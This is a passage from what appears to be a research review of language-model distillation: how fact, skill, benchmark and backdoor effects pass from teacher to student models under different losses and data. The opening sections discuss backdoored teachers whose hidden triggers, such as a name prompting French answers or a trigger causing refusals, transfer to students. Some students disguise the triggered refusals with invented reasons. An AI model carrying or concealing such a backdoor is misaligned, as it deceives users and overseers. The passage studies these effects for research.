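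The same-origin students inherited far more than the smaller ones, which is consistent with the theorem about shared starting weights. This pattern did not appear on GPQA or ARC-Challenge, where logits also had no clear advantage over sampled text.

A search for the exact sentence that the teachers used to refuse found no match in any student's answers, even those of the student that refused 85.5% of the time. Some students invented reasons for refusing, for example by treating the trigger as a typing error. A reader could easily mistake these answers for ordinary caution.

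### Why broad changes pass more easily

Mansurov and colleagues explain the contrast by how much of the teacher's output each property affects. Training on a benchmark changes the teacher's probabilities at many positions in any text, including lists of numbers, so even sampled text gives the student something to learn from. A backdoor has little effect on the teacher's output unless the trigger is present, so if the transfer set doesn't contain the trigger, the teacher's sampled text is almost exactly what the original model would have written.

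The first half of this explanation has some independent support. Tang and colleagues found that how often a teacher picks each number can carry much of a preference. An exam could shift those frequencies too, but nobody has checked whether the ARC teacher's numbers changed in this way. The contrast also depends on the ARC and Dolly results, because neither property clearly passed through sampled text on GPQA with number sequences.

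Distillation on logits passes on the backdoor, which shows that a backdoor leaves traces even on text without the trigger. These traces are in the small probabilities, like those of memorised random facts, so a sampled token seldom reveals them. With enough samples, the student should still be able to learn from them.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a far larger transfer set. Their teacher answered in French when the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise, and its students trained only on number sequences. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name (15.0% to 38.8% across three runs) and never on other prompts. A student trained on the sampled numbers alone needed 4.5 million sequences to pick up the behavior. Its rate of French answers to prompts with a woman's name peaked at 17.0%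 and ended at 8.5%, and it never answered other prompts in French.

That student had seen about 3.4 million examples before it gave its first French answer. Mansurov and colleagues trained each backdoor student on 9,000 examples (3,000 texts, three times each), nearly 400 times fewer. Their finding that sampled text carries no backdoor may therefore apply only to small transfer sets, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and behaviours. Dubiński and colleagues expect commercial distillation datasets to be much larger and more varied than their own. They think this could strengthen the transfer but did not test it.

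## Maths prompts that also improved coding and science

Distilling a language model on maths problems can also make it better at programming and science. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, found this using on-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects text that the student writes. The effect was strong in same-origin pairs and much weaker in cross-origin ones. Developers distil on maths problems far more often than on number sequences, so these results are closer to ordinary practice than those in the previous two sections.

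### One subject in training, several in testing

In each single-teacher run, Li and colleagues used prompts from one subject: maths, programming, science, or instruction following that a program can check. They removed every science question labelled as mathematics or computer science. A run lasted at most 200 steps, with 128 prompts per step and four student answers per prompt. The loss used the common shortcut of keeping one number per token.

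Li and colleagues tested other subjects as well as the one in the prompts. For programming, they used LiveCodeBench problems published between August 2024 and February 2025, later than any LiveCodeBench problem in the training prompts. For science, they used GPQA-Diamond. The maths tests included problems in Chinese and long problems made by chaining shorter ones together.

The two main students had 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both were Qwen maths models that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its much larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

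| Student | Same-origin teachers | Cross-origin teacher |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled model, 1.5B | JustRL-1.5B and Nemotron-1.5B | Polaris-7B |
| DeepSeek distilled model, 7B | Polaris-7B | Light-R1-14B |

Each same-origin teacher in the table is the student after further reinforcement learning. That training was in maths for JustRL and Polaris, and in several subjects for Nemotron.

### Gains outside the trained subject

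Both students clearly improved on LiveCodeBench after training only on maths prompts. With a same-origin teacher, maths and programming prompts worked about equally well, and both brought the student close to the teacher's score. With a cross-origin teacher, programming prompts consistently gave substantially better programming scores than maths prompts. In another cross-origin pair, Qwen3-32B taught a Qwen3-8B student on maths prompts. The student improved on English, Chinese and long maths problems, but its programming score barely changed.

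The pattern was similar for science. Nemotron's students scored about the same on GPQA-Diamond whether they were trained on maths prompts or science prompts, and well above where they started.

Li and colleagues plot the programming and science results as curves, without a table of final scores. They do give numbers for transfer in the other direction, from science and instruction-following prompts to maths. The scores below are averages over five maths benchmarks for the 1.5B student, which scored 8.8% before distillation.

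| Teacher | Prompts | Teacher's score | Student after | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | Maths | 16.7% | 15.8% | 89% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | Science and instructions | 16.7% | 14.9% | 77% |
| JustRL-1.5B | Science and instructions | 19.3% | 17.5% | 83% |

Replacing the maths prompts with science and instruction-following prompts lowered the accuracy of Nemotron's student by less than one point. (A row for JustRL with maths prompts repeats the teacher's score on all five benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.) These shares are far higher than 29%, the best result from number sequences after a control. Programming prompts also improved maths, and the gains extended to Chinese and long problems.

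The students seem to have learned how the teacher reasons rather than its answers. Li and colleagues built one set of 25,000 maths problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts and another that it never solved. Students trained on either set finished with nearly the same maths scores. Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher passes on its way of reasoning even through problems it gets wrong.

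A stronger teacher did not always produce a stronger student. Although Light-R1-14B is clearly better at maths than Polaris-7B, the 7B student learned much less from it and hardly improved on long problems. Li and colleagues attribute this to the teacher and student having different origins. However, each cross-origin teacher described here was also much larger than its student, while each same-origin teacher was the same size, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of origin from that of size.

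Two other papers report gains outside maths after maths-only distillation. *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports gains on tests of knowledge, instruction following and reasoning about code. In *SimOPD* (2026), every distillation method tested improved the student on GPQA, ARC-Challenge and a multidisciplinary exam. Its experiments include a Qwen3-8B teacher with a Qwen3-1.7B student, so cross-origin transfer may sometimes extend further than Li and colleagues found. But that student was a base model without the usual training to follow instructions, so some of its exam gains may come from learning to answer questions properly.

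### A teacher that made its student worse at science

JustRL is worse at science than the 1.5B student it taught. The student's GPQA-Diamond score fell after distillation, whether the prompts were about maths or science. A developer who wanted a better maths model and tested only maths would have missed this drop.

This result is also some of the best evidence that the changes come from the teacher. Nemotron and JustRL started as the same model and taught the same student, but on maths prompts one raised the student's science score and the other lowered it. Practice on maths can't explain both changes, so each teacher works as a rough control for the other. Neither is a clean teacher in the strict sense, because their extra training differed in many ways.

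### Two teachers with separate subjects

Developers often train a separate expert for each subject, then combine the experts in one student through prompt routing, which sends each prompt to the expert on its subject. This appears to let the student learn maths from one model and science from another.

Li and colleagues tested this with JustRL as the maths teacher and Nemotron as the teacher for science and instruction following. Nemotron is worse than JustRL at maths but better at science, programming and instruction following. As JustRL's share of the prompts grew, the student's scores in those last three areas fell toward JustRL's. Early in training, the student's GPQA-Diamond accuracy dropped by about 5%.

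Having fewer science prompts could explain that, so the researchers swapped the teachers' subjects. Nemotron now taught maths, and increasing its share of the prompts left fewer about science and instructions, but the same three scores still rose. The student moved toward whichever teacher had more of the prompts, regardless of subject, an effect Li and colleagues call a seesaw.

The trade-off is less obvious in maths. With JustRL as the maths teacher, the student's average over the five benchmarks stayed between 19.1% and 19.6% as JustRL's share of the prompts fell from 93% to 24%. It dropped to 17.4% at a share of 7%, and to 14.9% without JustRL. Giving the better teacher a fairly small share of the prompts was therefore enough for most of the benefit. The tables don't show the spread across repeated runs, so differences of half a point shouldn't count for much.

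Depending on the teachers' origins, more maths data could even make a student worse at maths. In another experiment with the 7B student, the cross-origin Light-R1-14B taught maths and the same-origin Polaris-7B taught science and instruction following. Raising the share of maths prompts from about a quarter to three quarters lowered the student's score on all four maths tests. Polaris is also strong at maths, scoring 95.2% on one of the four tests, and it was passing on that ability through its science and instruction-following prompts, which the extra maths prompts displaced. A student taught only maths, by Light-R1-14B alone, did worst.

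The researchers also taught a student with the two 1.5B teachers in turn. Its GPQA-Diamond score rose sharply while Nemotron taught it on science prompts, then fell back toward the original level when JustRL taught it on maths prompts. So a gain from one teacher may be lost during later distillation from another, even if the second teaches a different subject.

Li and colleagues warn developers not to treat prompt routing as "a strict capability or safety boundary", a warning that seems right for same-origin teachers. Suppose a developer trains one copy of a general model to be very good at finding security flaws, then uses it to teach a second copy only maths. These results suggest that the second copy could also become better at finding flaws, although the study did not test any hazardous skills.

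Other researchers have tried to use the overlap between experts or limit the damage from it. *MOPD-Router* (2026) chooses a teacher for each token instead of each prompt, because teachers from other subjects can give useful corrections. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) has the other teachers score the same text and uses their scores to limit updates that would make the student worse at their subjects. Both methods are meant to make the student good at every subject rather than to keep a particular ability out of the student.

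### What the two models' top 16 tokens have in common

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of a shared origin to how similarly the teacher and student rank possible next tokens. At each position, they compare the teacher's 16 most probable tokens with the student's 16 and measure the share that appear in both sets. If 12 do, the overlap is 75%.

Same-origin pairs started with a higher overlap, which rose markedly during training. In cross-origin pairs it stayed flat or fell, although the loss was the same. On this account, a same-origin student becomes more like its teacher overall, so it improves in every subject, while a cross-origin student learns to agree with its teacher on the kind of text it trains on and little else. The pattern also fits the one-step theorem about shared starting weights.

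*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the source of the measure, found that the tokens on both lists held 97% to 99% of each model's probability throughout training. The models almost never write the other tokens on the lists, so a rise in overlap is mostly a change in how the two models rank unlikely tokens. Overlap is a sensitive sign that the models are becoming similar, but it can rise a lot without much change in what the student writes.

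*O²PD* (2026) cites earlier evidence that rising overlap largely explains which runs succeed. This does not show whether overlap causes the broad transfer or only accompanies it. Li and colleagues did not raise the overlap in a cross-origin pair to see whether its gains spread to other subjects. They also don't report overlap separately for prompts outside the training subject, which would test more directly whether the student had moved closer to its teacher in every subject.

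One of the researchers' comparisons suggests that overlap is at best a rough guide. They taught the 7B student with Light-R1-7B, a same-origin teacher made by ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The overlap rose less than with Polaris, but the student still came close to its teacher's maths score. They caution that in large-scale training they often see fine-tuned teachers fail to pass on all their expertise.

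### Pretraining and translation

Experiments with other kinds of distillation have given conflicting results about how far the effects spread. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, found larger gains outside the training material than on it. For each of 24 teachers, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student from scratch on 50 billion tokens of educational web text. The loss combined ordinary next-token prediction with the forward KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities. The teachers had 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and had trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens of the same kind of text.

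They measured the students by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability a model gives the correct next token. A perplexity of 12 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 12 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On unseen text from the training source, the best teacher improved the student's perplexity by 4.3% compared with a student trained without a teacher. On 11 outside collections, including code, maths, court cases and biomedical questions, the best improvement was 8.9%. It came from a different teacher, which gave a 4.2% improvement on the training source.

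The 8.9% is a little high because Lu and Liu chose the best mix of the two losses separately for each kind of test. When they chose one mix per teacher for all the tests, the best off-task improvement was 7.7%, still well above 4.3%.

A good part of the wider gain may come simply from training on soft labels, rather than from the teacher's knowledge. One of the 24 teachers had the same size and training budget as the student and differed only in its random seed. It had no obvious extra knowledge to pass on, but it improved the student's perplexity by 1.0% on the training source and 3.5% outside it. The smaller 0.7B teacher, with the same token budget, made the student slightly worse on the training source and 1.6% better outside it.

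Broad gains in pretraining don't require the teacher and student to start from the same weights, since an 8B teacher and a 1.7B student can't share them. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who trained their students on one subject and tested them on another, whereas educational web text already touches on most subjects. But Lu and Liu found a similar limit on what strong teachers can do. With 300 billion tokens of training, the 8B teacher improved the student by 7.2% on the outside collections, compared with 7.6% for a teacher of the student's own size.

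Paudel, Ginn and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality*, found much narrower transfer. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts a few tokens at a time and a large one accepts or rejects them, which saves time if most are accepted. The acceptance rate equals 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, so it directly measures how closely they match. Paudel and colleagues distilled the large model into the small one to raise this rate in 13 languages, nine of which have little text online.

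They expected that a student distilled only on translation would match its teacher better on translation but not on story writing in the same language. Translation improved in every language, but in many languages the student's stories matched the teacher's less closely than before. Some of the translation gains were very large. A Qwen student's score for translating into Nepali rose from 5.0 to 35.4 on a scale that measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human one, which closed 84% of the gap to its teacher's score of 41.3.

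They also expected distillation on general text in each language to give a more balanced improvement, but it helped with both tasks in some languages and harmed both in others. The general text was often scarce and unvaried. There were as few as 46,000 tokens for Occitan, and collections for such languages can consist largely of Bible translations or children's stories. A transfer set probably has to contain varied text to give broad improvement.

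These pairs were a 9B model with a 0.8B one and a 3B model with a 1B one, and the students trained on text from the teacher or from existing documents instead of text they had generated themselves. Li and colleagues would expect narrow transfer between teachers and students of different origins, but so much else differed that this is weak support for their account. The acceptance rate also measures agreement, not quality. A student whose stories differ more from its teacher's hasn't necessarily become worse at writing them, and nobody scored the stories.

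### New abilities or better use of old ones

The main reservation about the Li results is that the students could already program and answer science questions, so distillation may have taught them to use those abilities better without adding to them.

Polaris-7B, one of the teachers, is the 7B student with extra training in maths, so any lead it has over the student in programming must have come from practising maths. That practice most likely improved general habits, such as working through a problem for longer or checking a result before moving on. These habits would also help with programming and science, and a teacher could correct them in a student on prompts about almost any subject.

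In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) reproduced much of the gain from on-policy distillation without a teacher. They trained a student, Qwen3-1.7B, only on the 20% of its own tokens that it had considered least likely, and applied the same fixed penalty to each token instead of a teacher's correction, which varies from token to token. The student improved about as much on a maths contest as it did with a real teacher, a 4B model from the same family.

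They then made the penalty larger where the student was less certain of the next token, and trained five models this way using only maths questions, without a teacher or answers. All five also scored higher outside maths, by 1.5 to 4.5 points on GPQA-Diamond and by 1.2 to 1.9 points on MBPP+, a programming test. So at least some improvement outside maths doesn't depend on a teacher.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from longer reasoning. The answers grew longer during training and contained more words such as "wait" and "but". When Ding and Zhang excluded the positions where such words were likely candidates, most of the gain disappeared. Qwen3-1.7B also has a built-in mode for long reasoning, which they had switched off. Switching it on raised the original model's average score on three maths contests from 9.6% to 35.2%. This was almost as large a gain as training without a teacher,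 which raised the score to 35.8% with the mode off.

Students in the Li experiments had less untapped ability of this kind, because DeepSeek had already trained them on long reasoning. A fixed penalty also can't explain why Nemotron raised a student's science score while JustRL lowered it, so something specific to each teacher did pass to the student. It may have been a habit rather than knowledge of chemistry or physics. A student could do worse on GPQA-Diamond without forgetting any facts, because it had picked up a style of reasoning that suits contest maths but not science.

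The experiments can't settle this because they report only overall scores. Sampling each student repeatedly before distillation would show whether it could already sometimes answer the questions it later got right. It would also help to test facts and skills separately, since they may transfer at different rates. Every student in the Li experiments had some knowledge of programming, so a student with none would be a harder test.

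## Facts and skills transfer at different rates

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested facts and skills separately. They invented both the facts and the reasoning task, so they knew what their students could do before distillation. In their main experiments, on-policy distillation with the usual reverse KL transferred most of a new skill but few new facts. Switching to the forward KL transferred many more facts.

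### Lookup tables as facts, branching calculations as skill

Each fact is a table of 100 random digits, one for every pair of digits. A model can't work out one entry from the others, so it has to memorise them all. To apply a table to two four-digit numbers, the model looks up the pair of first digits, then the pair of second digits, and so on. For example, table 1 turns 1234 and 5678 into 8495, because its entries for (1, 5), (2, 6), (3, 7) and (4, 8) are 8, 4, 9 and 5. The prompt names the table but never shows its contents.

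Skill is the ability to combine lookups in the right order. In a chain, each step uses the result of the previous step. In a tree, the model works out separate branches and then has to go back for an earlier result. The example below arranges the same four numbers and three tables as a chain and as a tree, where ∘₁ means table 1.

| Step | Chain: ((1234 ∘₁ 5678) ∘₂ 9012) ∘₃ 3456 | Tree: (1234 ∘₁ 5678) ∘₃ (9012 ∘₂ 3456) |
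|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1234 ∘₁ 5678 = 8495 | 1234 ∘₁ 5678 = 8495 |
| 2 | 8495 ∘₂ 9012 = 7688 | 9012 ∘₂ 3456 = 9508 |
| 3 | 7688 ∘₃ 3456 = 7701 | 8495 ∘₃ 9508 = 7122 |

A model that has learned all three tables will still fail on the tree if it carries 8495 directly into step 2. The real tests had seven steps, which allow 429 different tree shapes.

Tang and Yang made 25 tables and taught 20 of them to four small models (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-2B and OLMo3-7B), using single lookups and chains. These models were the students. For each student, they trained copies further to make three teachers and kept an unchanged copy as a clean teacher, so every teacher and student formed a same-origin pair.

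| Teacher | Extra training | Score on the five withheld tables | Score on unseen tree shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact teacher | The five withheld tables | 100% | 0.1% to 0.6% |
| Skill teacher | Trees that use the 20 known tables | 0% | 97.8% to 100% |
| Combined teacher | Both | 100% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Clean teacher | None | 0% to 0.1% | 0.2% to 1.8% |

The students then made three passes through 20,000 prompts, writing answers and training to match the teacher on them by minimising the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary. The fact teacher's students trained on chains that included lookups in the withheld tables. The skill teacher's students trained on trees of 64 different shapes and were tested on 128 shapes that neither they nor the teacher had seen.

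### What passed under the reverse KL

Averaged over the four models, students of the skill teacher solved 79.10% of the unseen trees, compared with 0.72% for students of the clean teacher, and closed about 79% of the gap. They did only slightly better, at 80.96%, on shapes that the teacher had seen in training but they had not. So the students had learned a general way of handling branches. The gain can't have come from new facts, because every test used tables the students already knew.

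Students of the fact teacher correctly answered only 13.12% of single lookups in the withheld tables, compared with 0.03% for the control. They answered 0.54% of seven-step chains made entirely of such lookups. When allowed 32 attempts at each question, they still did much better on the unseen trees, with at least one correct attempt for 88.11% of the trees, 15.74% of the single lookups and 2.58% of the chains. The same was true of students of the combined teacher.

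Lack of practice can't explain the weak result on facts. The prompts contained an average of 2.8 withheld lookups each, and every lookup uses four entries, so each of the 500 missing entries came up roughly 1,300 times over the whole run.

However, 13% probably understates how much leaked, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. If the students learned every part of the tables equally well, 13.12% correct answers implies that they got about 60% of digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. One of the wrong answers that Tang and Yang print fits this estimate, since it has 0135 where the table has 8135. The result for chains adds little, because one wrong digit anywhere in the seven steps usually makes the final answer wrong. Models also differed a lot. Gemma-2-2B answered 32.95% of the single lookups correctly, which under the same assumption would mean it got about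 three in four digits right.

The worked answers show how the two kinds of failure differ. A student of the fact teacher laid out a chain correctly and passed each result to the next step, but used wrong values. Another student, which had learned the withheld tables through the forward KL, recalled every value in an unseen tree correctly but worked through it from left to right as if it were a chain.

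The two kinds of training also changed different parts of the models. In Qwen3-4B, learning facts mostly changed the last quarter of the layers, while learning the skill changed the early and middle layers most. Across three of the models, the weight changes from the two kinds of teacher had a cosine similarity of at most 0.046. Unrelated changes to millions of weights would also have a similarity close to zero, so this figure is weaker evidence than the difference in which layers changed.

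### The direction of the KL divergence

In standard on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the loss is the reverse KL. Ordinary distillation on a fixed text usually combines the teacher's text with the forward KL. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that who writes the text and which loss is used are separate choices, and Tang and Yang tested all four combinations on two models. The table gives accuracy for three of the combinations on single lookups in the withheld tables.

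| Model | Reverse KL, student's text | Forward KL, student's text | Forward KL, teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.95% | 54.10% | 54.05% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.95% | 94.10% | 93.00% |

Training with the forward KL raised accuracy about fivefold in Qwen3-4B and nearly threefold in Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy was almost the same whoever wrote the text. Sequence distillation trains the student on tokens sampled from the teacher, which is a noisy way of minimising the forward KL, so a student will probably pick up facts stated in the teacher's written answers.

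For the skill, who wrote the training text mattered more. Tang and Yang measured how improbable the student found a correct worked answer, in bits, where one bit fewer means the answer is twice as probable. Under the forward KL, switching from the teacher's text to the student's own reduced this from 2.13 to 1.15 bits in Qwen3-4B and from 17.40 to 13.65 bits in Gemma-2-2B. They conclude that the direction of the KL governs the transfer of facts and that student-written text drives the transfer of skill. The Gemma-2-2B results don't quite fit this conclusion. When that model trained on its own text, replacing the reverse KL with the forward KL reduced the measure from 25.65 to 13.65 bits, a bigger improvement than any from changing the writer. However, the forward KL is closely related to this measure, so the comparison favours it.

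### Why the reverse KL pulls so weakly toward an unknown answer

The reason lies in how hard each loss pushes on the logit of the right answer. Write p for the teacher's probabilities, q for the student's, z for the student's logits and c for the correct token. The forward KL, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), pushes on the correct token's logit exactly as soft labels do at T = 1, so its derivative is

q_c − p_c

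The reverse KL is R = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ). Raising z_c raises q_c at the rate q_c(1 − q_c) and lowers every other qᵢ at the rate qᵢq_c. Putting these rates into the derivative of R gives

q_c × (log(q_c / p_c) − R)

Training moves the logit in the opposite direction to the derivative, so the logit rises when the derivative is negative. Every term in the second expression is multiplied by q_c, the probability the student already assigns to the right answer.

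Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The teacher assigns a probability of 0.99 to the right one and 0.01 to the wrong one, while the student assigns 0.001 to the right one and 0.999 to the wrong one.

- Forward KL: 0.001 − 0.99 = −0.989
- Reverse KL: R = 0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.99) + 0.999 × log(0.999 / 0.01) = 4.59, so the derivative is 0.001 × (−6.90 − 4.59) = −0.0115

The forward KL pulls the right answer up about 86 times harder than the reverse KL. The reverse KL's pull is weak even though its penalty for the student's confident mistake is large, at 4.59. This contradicts Tang and Yang's explanation that the reverse KL barely penalizes a student for giving the right answer negligible probability. *D²-OPD* (2026) derives the same limits for the two pulls with any number of tokens. As the student's probability for a token falls to zero, the forward pull approaches the teacher's full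 probability and the reverse pull vanishes. Its method uses the forward KL for that reason.

The common shortcut of using one number per token gives the same pull on average, but very unevenly. When the student writes the wrong token, which it does 999 times in 1,000, the correction moves the right token's logit by only 0.0046. The other 60% of the average pull comes from the one time in 1,000 when the student writes the right token, which may never happen during training if the answer is rare enough. Another common version compares the two models only on the student's most likely tokens, so an answer outside that list gets no direct pull. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that a student learned maths almost as well when the loss covered only tokens on both models' top-16 lists. The teacher was therefore mostly reordering tokens to which the student already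 gave high probability, which is enough to improve reasoning but not to supply an unfamiliar name or date.

The calculation assumes that the student is confidently wrong. If the student spreads its probability evenly over ten digits, giving each 0.1, and the teacher splits its remaining 0.01 among the nine wrong digits, the reverse pull is −0.61 and the forward pull −0.89, a much smaller difference. Tang and Yang report that students under the reverse KL did end up spreading their probability over digits they could not tell apart, and that training then stalled. So the weak pull probably explains the slow start better than the stall. The learning rate may also matter, because it was about 33 times lower than the one used to train the teachers. A longer run or a higher learning rate might pass on more facts, so the reverse KL seems more likely to slow the transfer of facts than to prevent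 it.

Other losses mix the two directions, and Tang and Yang tried three of them on Qwen3-4B with student-written text.

| Loss | Withheld facts, from the fact teacher | Unseen trees, from the skill teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None (before distillation) | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Reverse KL | 10.9% | 76.8% |
| Forward KL | 54.1% | 76.4% |
| GKD, which compares both models with their average | 9.1% | 70.6% |
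| EOPD, which adds the forward KL where the teacher is uncertain | 13.7% | 78.7% |
| ToDi, which weights both directions for each token | 64.3% | 86.4% |

The calculation predicts GKD's result, since its pull on the right answer in the two-token example is only −0.003. EOPD probably fails on facts because a teacher that has memorised a table is rarely uncertain about it, so EOPD seldom switches on the forward KL. A developer who wants the skill without the facts loses very little skill by choosing the reverse KL over the forward KL, though ToDi did better than either on both tests. These are single runs, and Tang and Yang used one random seed throughout, so differences of a few points between losses may not replicate.

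### Recent events and competition maths

Tang and Yang repeated the comparison with natural language. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base after general training to follow instructions. One teacher, a copy of the student, trained on 809 questions and answers about things that became public in 2026, after the base model's training data ended. The other teacher trained on worked solutions to competition maths problems. On-policy distillation used the reverse KL divergence.

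| Model | Recent facts (809 questions) | Competition maths (201 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 11.25% | 17.41% |
| Fact teacher | 84.55% | 13.93% |
| Maths teacher | 12.24% | 43.78% |
| Student of the fact teacher | 9.64% | 19.40% |
| Student of the maths teacher | 10.75% | 23.88% |

The fact teacher's student gained none of its teacher's 73-point lead. It answered 91 questions correctly before distillation and 78 after, a drop small enough to be chance. The maths teacher's student gained 6.47 points, about a quarter of the gap between it and its teacher.

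The maths result is less secure than it looks. The gain is 13 problems out of 201, which could plausibly be chance if the two models' errors are independent. The fact teacher's student also gained four problems, although its teacher was worse at maths than the student was. Relative to that student, the maths teacher's contribution is nine problems, or 17% of the gap. The synthetic trees are much better evidence that skills transfer.

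The result on facts is more informative because the test made transfer easy. The student practised on the same questions it was later tested on, and the fact teacher had trained on all the answers, so every prompt required a fact the student lacked. In ordinary distillation, on maths or news summaries for example, the prompts would almost never involve the teacher's other knowledge, so off-task facts would be even less likely to transfer under the reverse KL.

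This does not settle what happens under the forward KL, which Behrens and Zdeborová's students were in effect minimising when they recovered labels they were never shown. Tang and Yang did not test strictly off-task facts, but they could with their existing models, by distilling the combined teacher on trees that use only known tables and then testing the student on the withheld ones. Running that test under both directions of the KL would show how much of the protection comes from the loss and how much from leaving the withheld tables out of the distillation data.

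### Added ability or better sampling

Researchers disagree about whether on-policy distillation gives a student new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. They usually test this with pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts. If the original model catches up with the distilled one as K grows, distillation has probably made the model more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems.

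Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, distilled several Qwen3 teachers into Qwen3-1.7B-Base and tested the students on maths problems. The students clearly outperformed the original model with up to 64 attempts per problem, but the original model reached about the same level when it had many more. The researchers describe on-policy distillation as an "exploration catalyst" that doesn't raise the student's maximum performance.

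Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, found more mixed results across eight pairs of student and teacher. All eight students scored higher after distillation when given a single attempt. When given the most attempts, between 128 and 1,024 depending on the test, three of the four maths students scored 2.5 to 7.9 points lower than before distillation. The fourth gained 4.3 points, and the two programming students gained 7.2 and 17.8.

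A student can get better at solving problems in one attempt and worse at solving them at least once in 1,024 attempts, because the two measures give weight to different problems. Suppose distillation raises a student's chance of solving one problem from 50% to 70% and lowers its chance on a much harder one from 0.3% to 0.05%. Its average score on one attempt rises from 25% to 35%. With 1,024 attempts, it almost certainly solves the first problem either way, but its chance of solving the second falls from 95% to 40%. Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the teacher is better than the student at every problem.

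Tang and Yang cite the Qwen3 technical report, in which on-policy distillation raised pass@64 in maths while reinforcement learning from the same starting model did not. But a rise in pass@K is weak evidence that a teacher contributed anything, because Ding and Zhang more than doubled pass@32 on three maths contests without a teacher, by training models to suppress their own unlikely tokens. They also found that a 4B teacher gave misleading guidance on about 31% of final answers to maths problems, rewarding wrong answers or penalising right ones. Training only on those answers worked about as well as training on all of them.

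*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* nevertheless argues that a teacher has to offer something new. A 1.5B student closed more than 80% of the gap with a teacher that had received extra reinforcement learning in maths. It gained nothing from a 7B teacher that scored slightly higher but had the same training as the student. When the researchers used the improved 1.5B model as the student and its earlier version as the teacher, it lost everything it had gained. Distillation can therefore lower a student's reasoning skill as well as raise it.

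In such cases, teachers don't seem to pass on the answers, as Li and colleagues' maths experiments already suggested. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and reports that teachers with the same training as the student didn't help, even on problems those teachers solved every time. It proposes that students learn the pattern of where the teacher is confident and where it is uncertain. In Tang and Yang's terms, that would be closer to a skill than to a fact.

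Their own students give clearer evidence of a new ability than the maths contest results do. Before distillation, Qwen3-4B solved only 1.45% of a set of trees, even with 32 attempts at each, so it did not already have a skill that repeated sampling could readily reveal. After distillation, it solved most unseen trees in the same number of attempts. The new ability still built on existing skills, since the students could already look up the tables and follow a chain.

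Two other experiments seem to contradict the finding on facts. In the first, Ge and colleagues distilled two 8B teachers into Qwen3-1.7B on factual questions. With one attempt per question, accuracy rose only from 9.5% to 10.5% for one student and 10.7% for the other. With 1,024 attempts, it rose from 29.1% to 38.0% and 37.6%. The students could have learned new facts that they rarely recall, which would fit a weak pull. But the questions came from well-known trivia collections published between 2017 and 2023, so the students may have met many of the answers in their original training. A student that guesses more widely will also find more right answers in 1,024 attempts. The experiment had no clean-teacher control, so these explanations are hard to separate.

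In the second, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used one model as both teacher and student, but only the teacher could read reference material in its prompt. They tested whether the student learned new facts from Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025. Qwen2.5-7B initially answered every question about these articles wrongly.

| Training method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
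|---|---|---|
| Reading the articles as ordinary training text | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

So on-policy distillation can pass on facts very well. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, didn't name a disaster, so the student could also use the facts when a question didn't point to them. Shenfeld and colleagues describe their method using the reverse KL, but report that the forward KL worked best in practice. Their result therefore agrees with the experiments on random tables, and extends the forward KL result from digits to real events.

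## Explanations and textbooks written by a teacher model

Tang and Yang's forward KL results suggest that a student readily learns facts its teacher writes out, so how much off-task knowledge it gains depends largely on what the teacher writes about. A short explanation before each answer can include some facts from other subjects, and a synthetic corpus of textbooks can include far more.

Most of the experiments below had no clean-teacher control, so they are better evidence of what students could do after training than of how much of that ability came from the teacher.

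### What an explanation contains

Suppose a student is learning to answer yes-or-no questions about cooking, and one question asks whether a tablespoon of salt will dissolve in a glass of water. The answer "yes" gives the student at most one bit of information. A teacher that explains its answer might write that a glass holds about 250 ml, that 100 ml of water dissolves about 36 g of salt, and that a tablespoon of salt weighs about 18 g. By training on this explanation, the student sees a fact of chemistry, the solubility of salt, and practises comparing a quantity with a limit, which is useful in many other subjects.

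Developers usually keep an explanation only if its final answer matches the known correct one, as *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes. This filter doesn't check the steps. An explanation that correctly answers "yes" would pass even if it gave a wrong figure for the solubility of salt or included true facts that the question didn't need.

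### Maths lessons that cost other abilities

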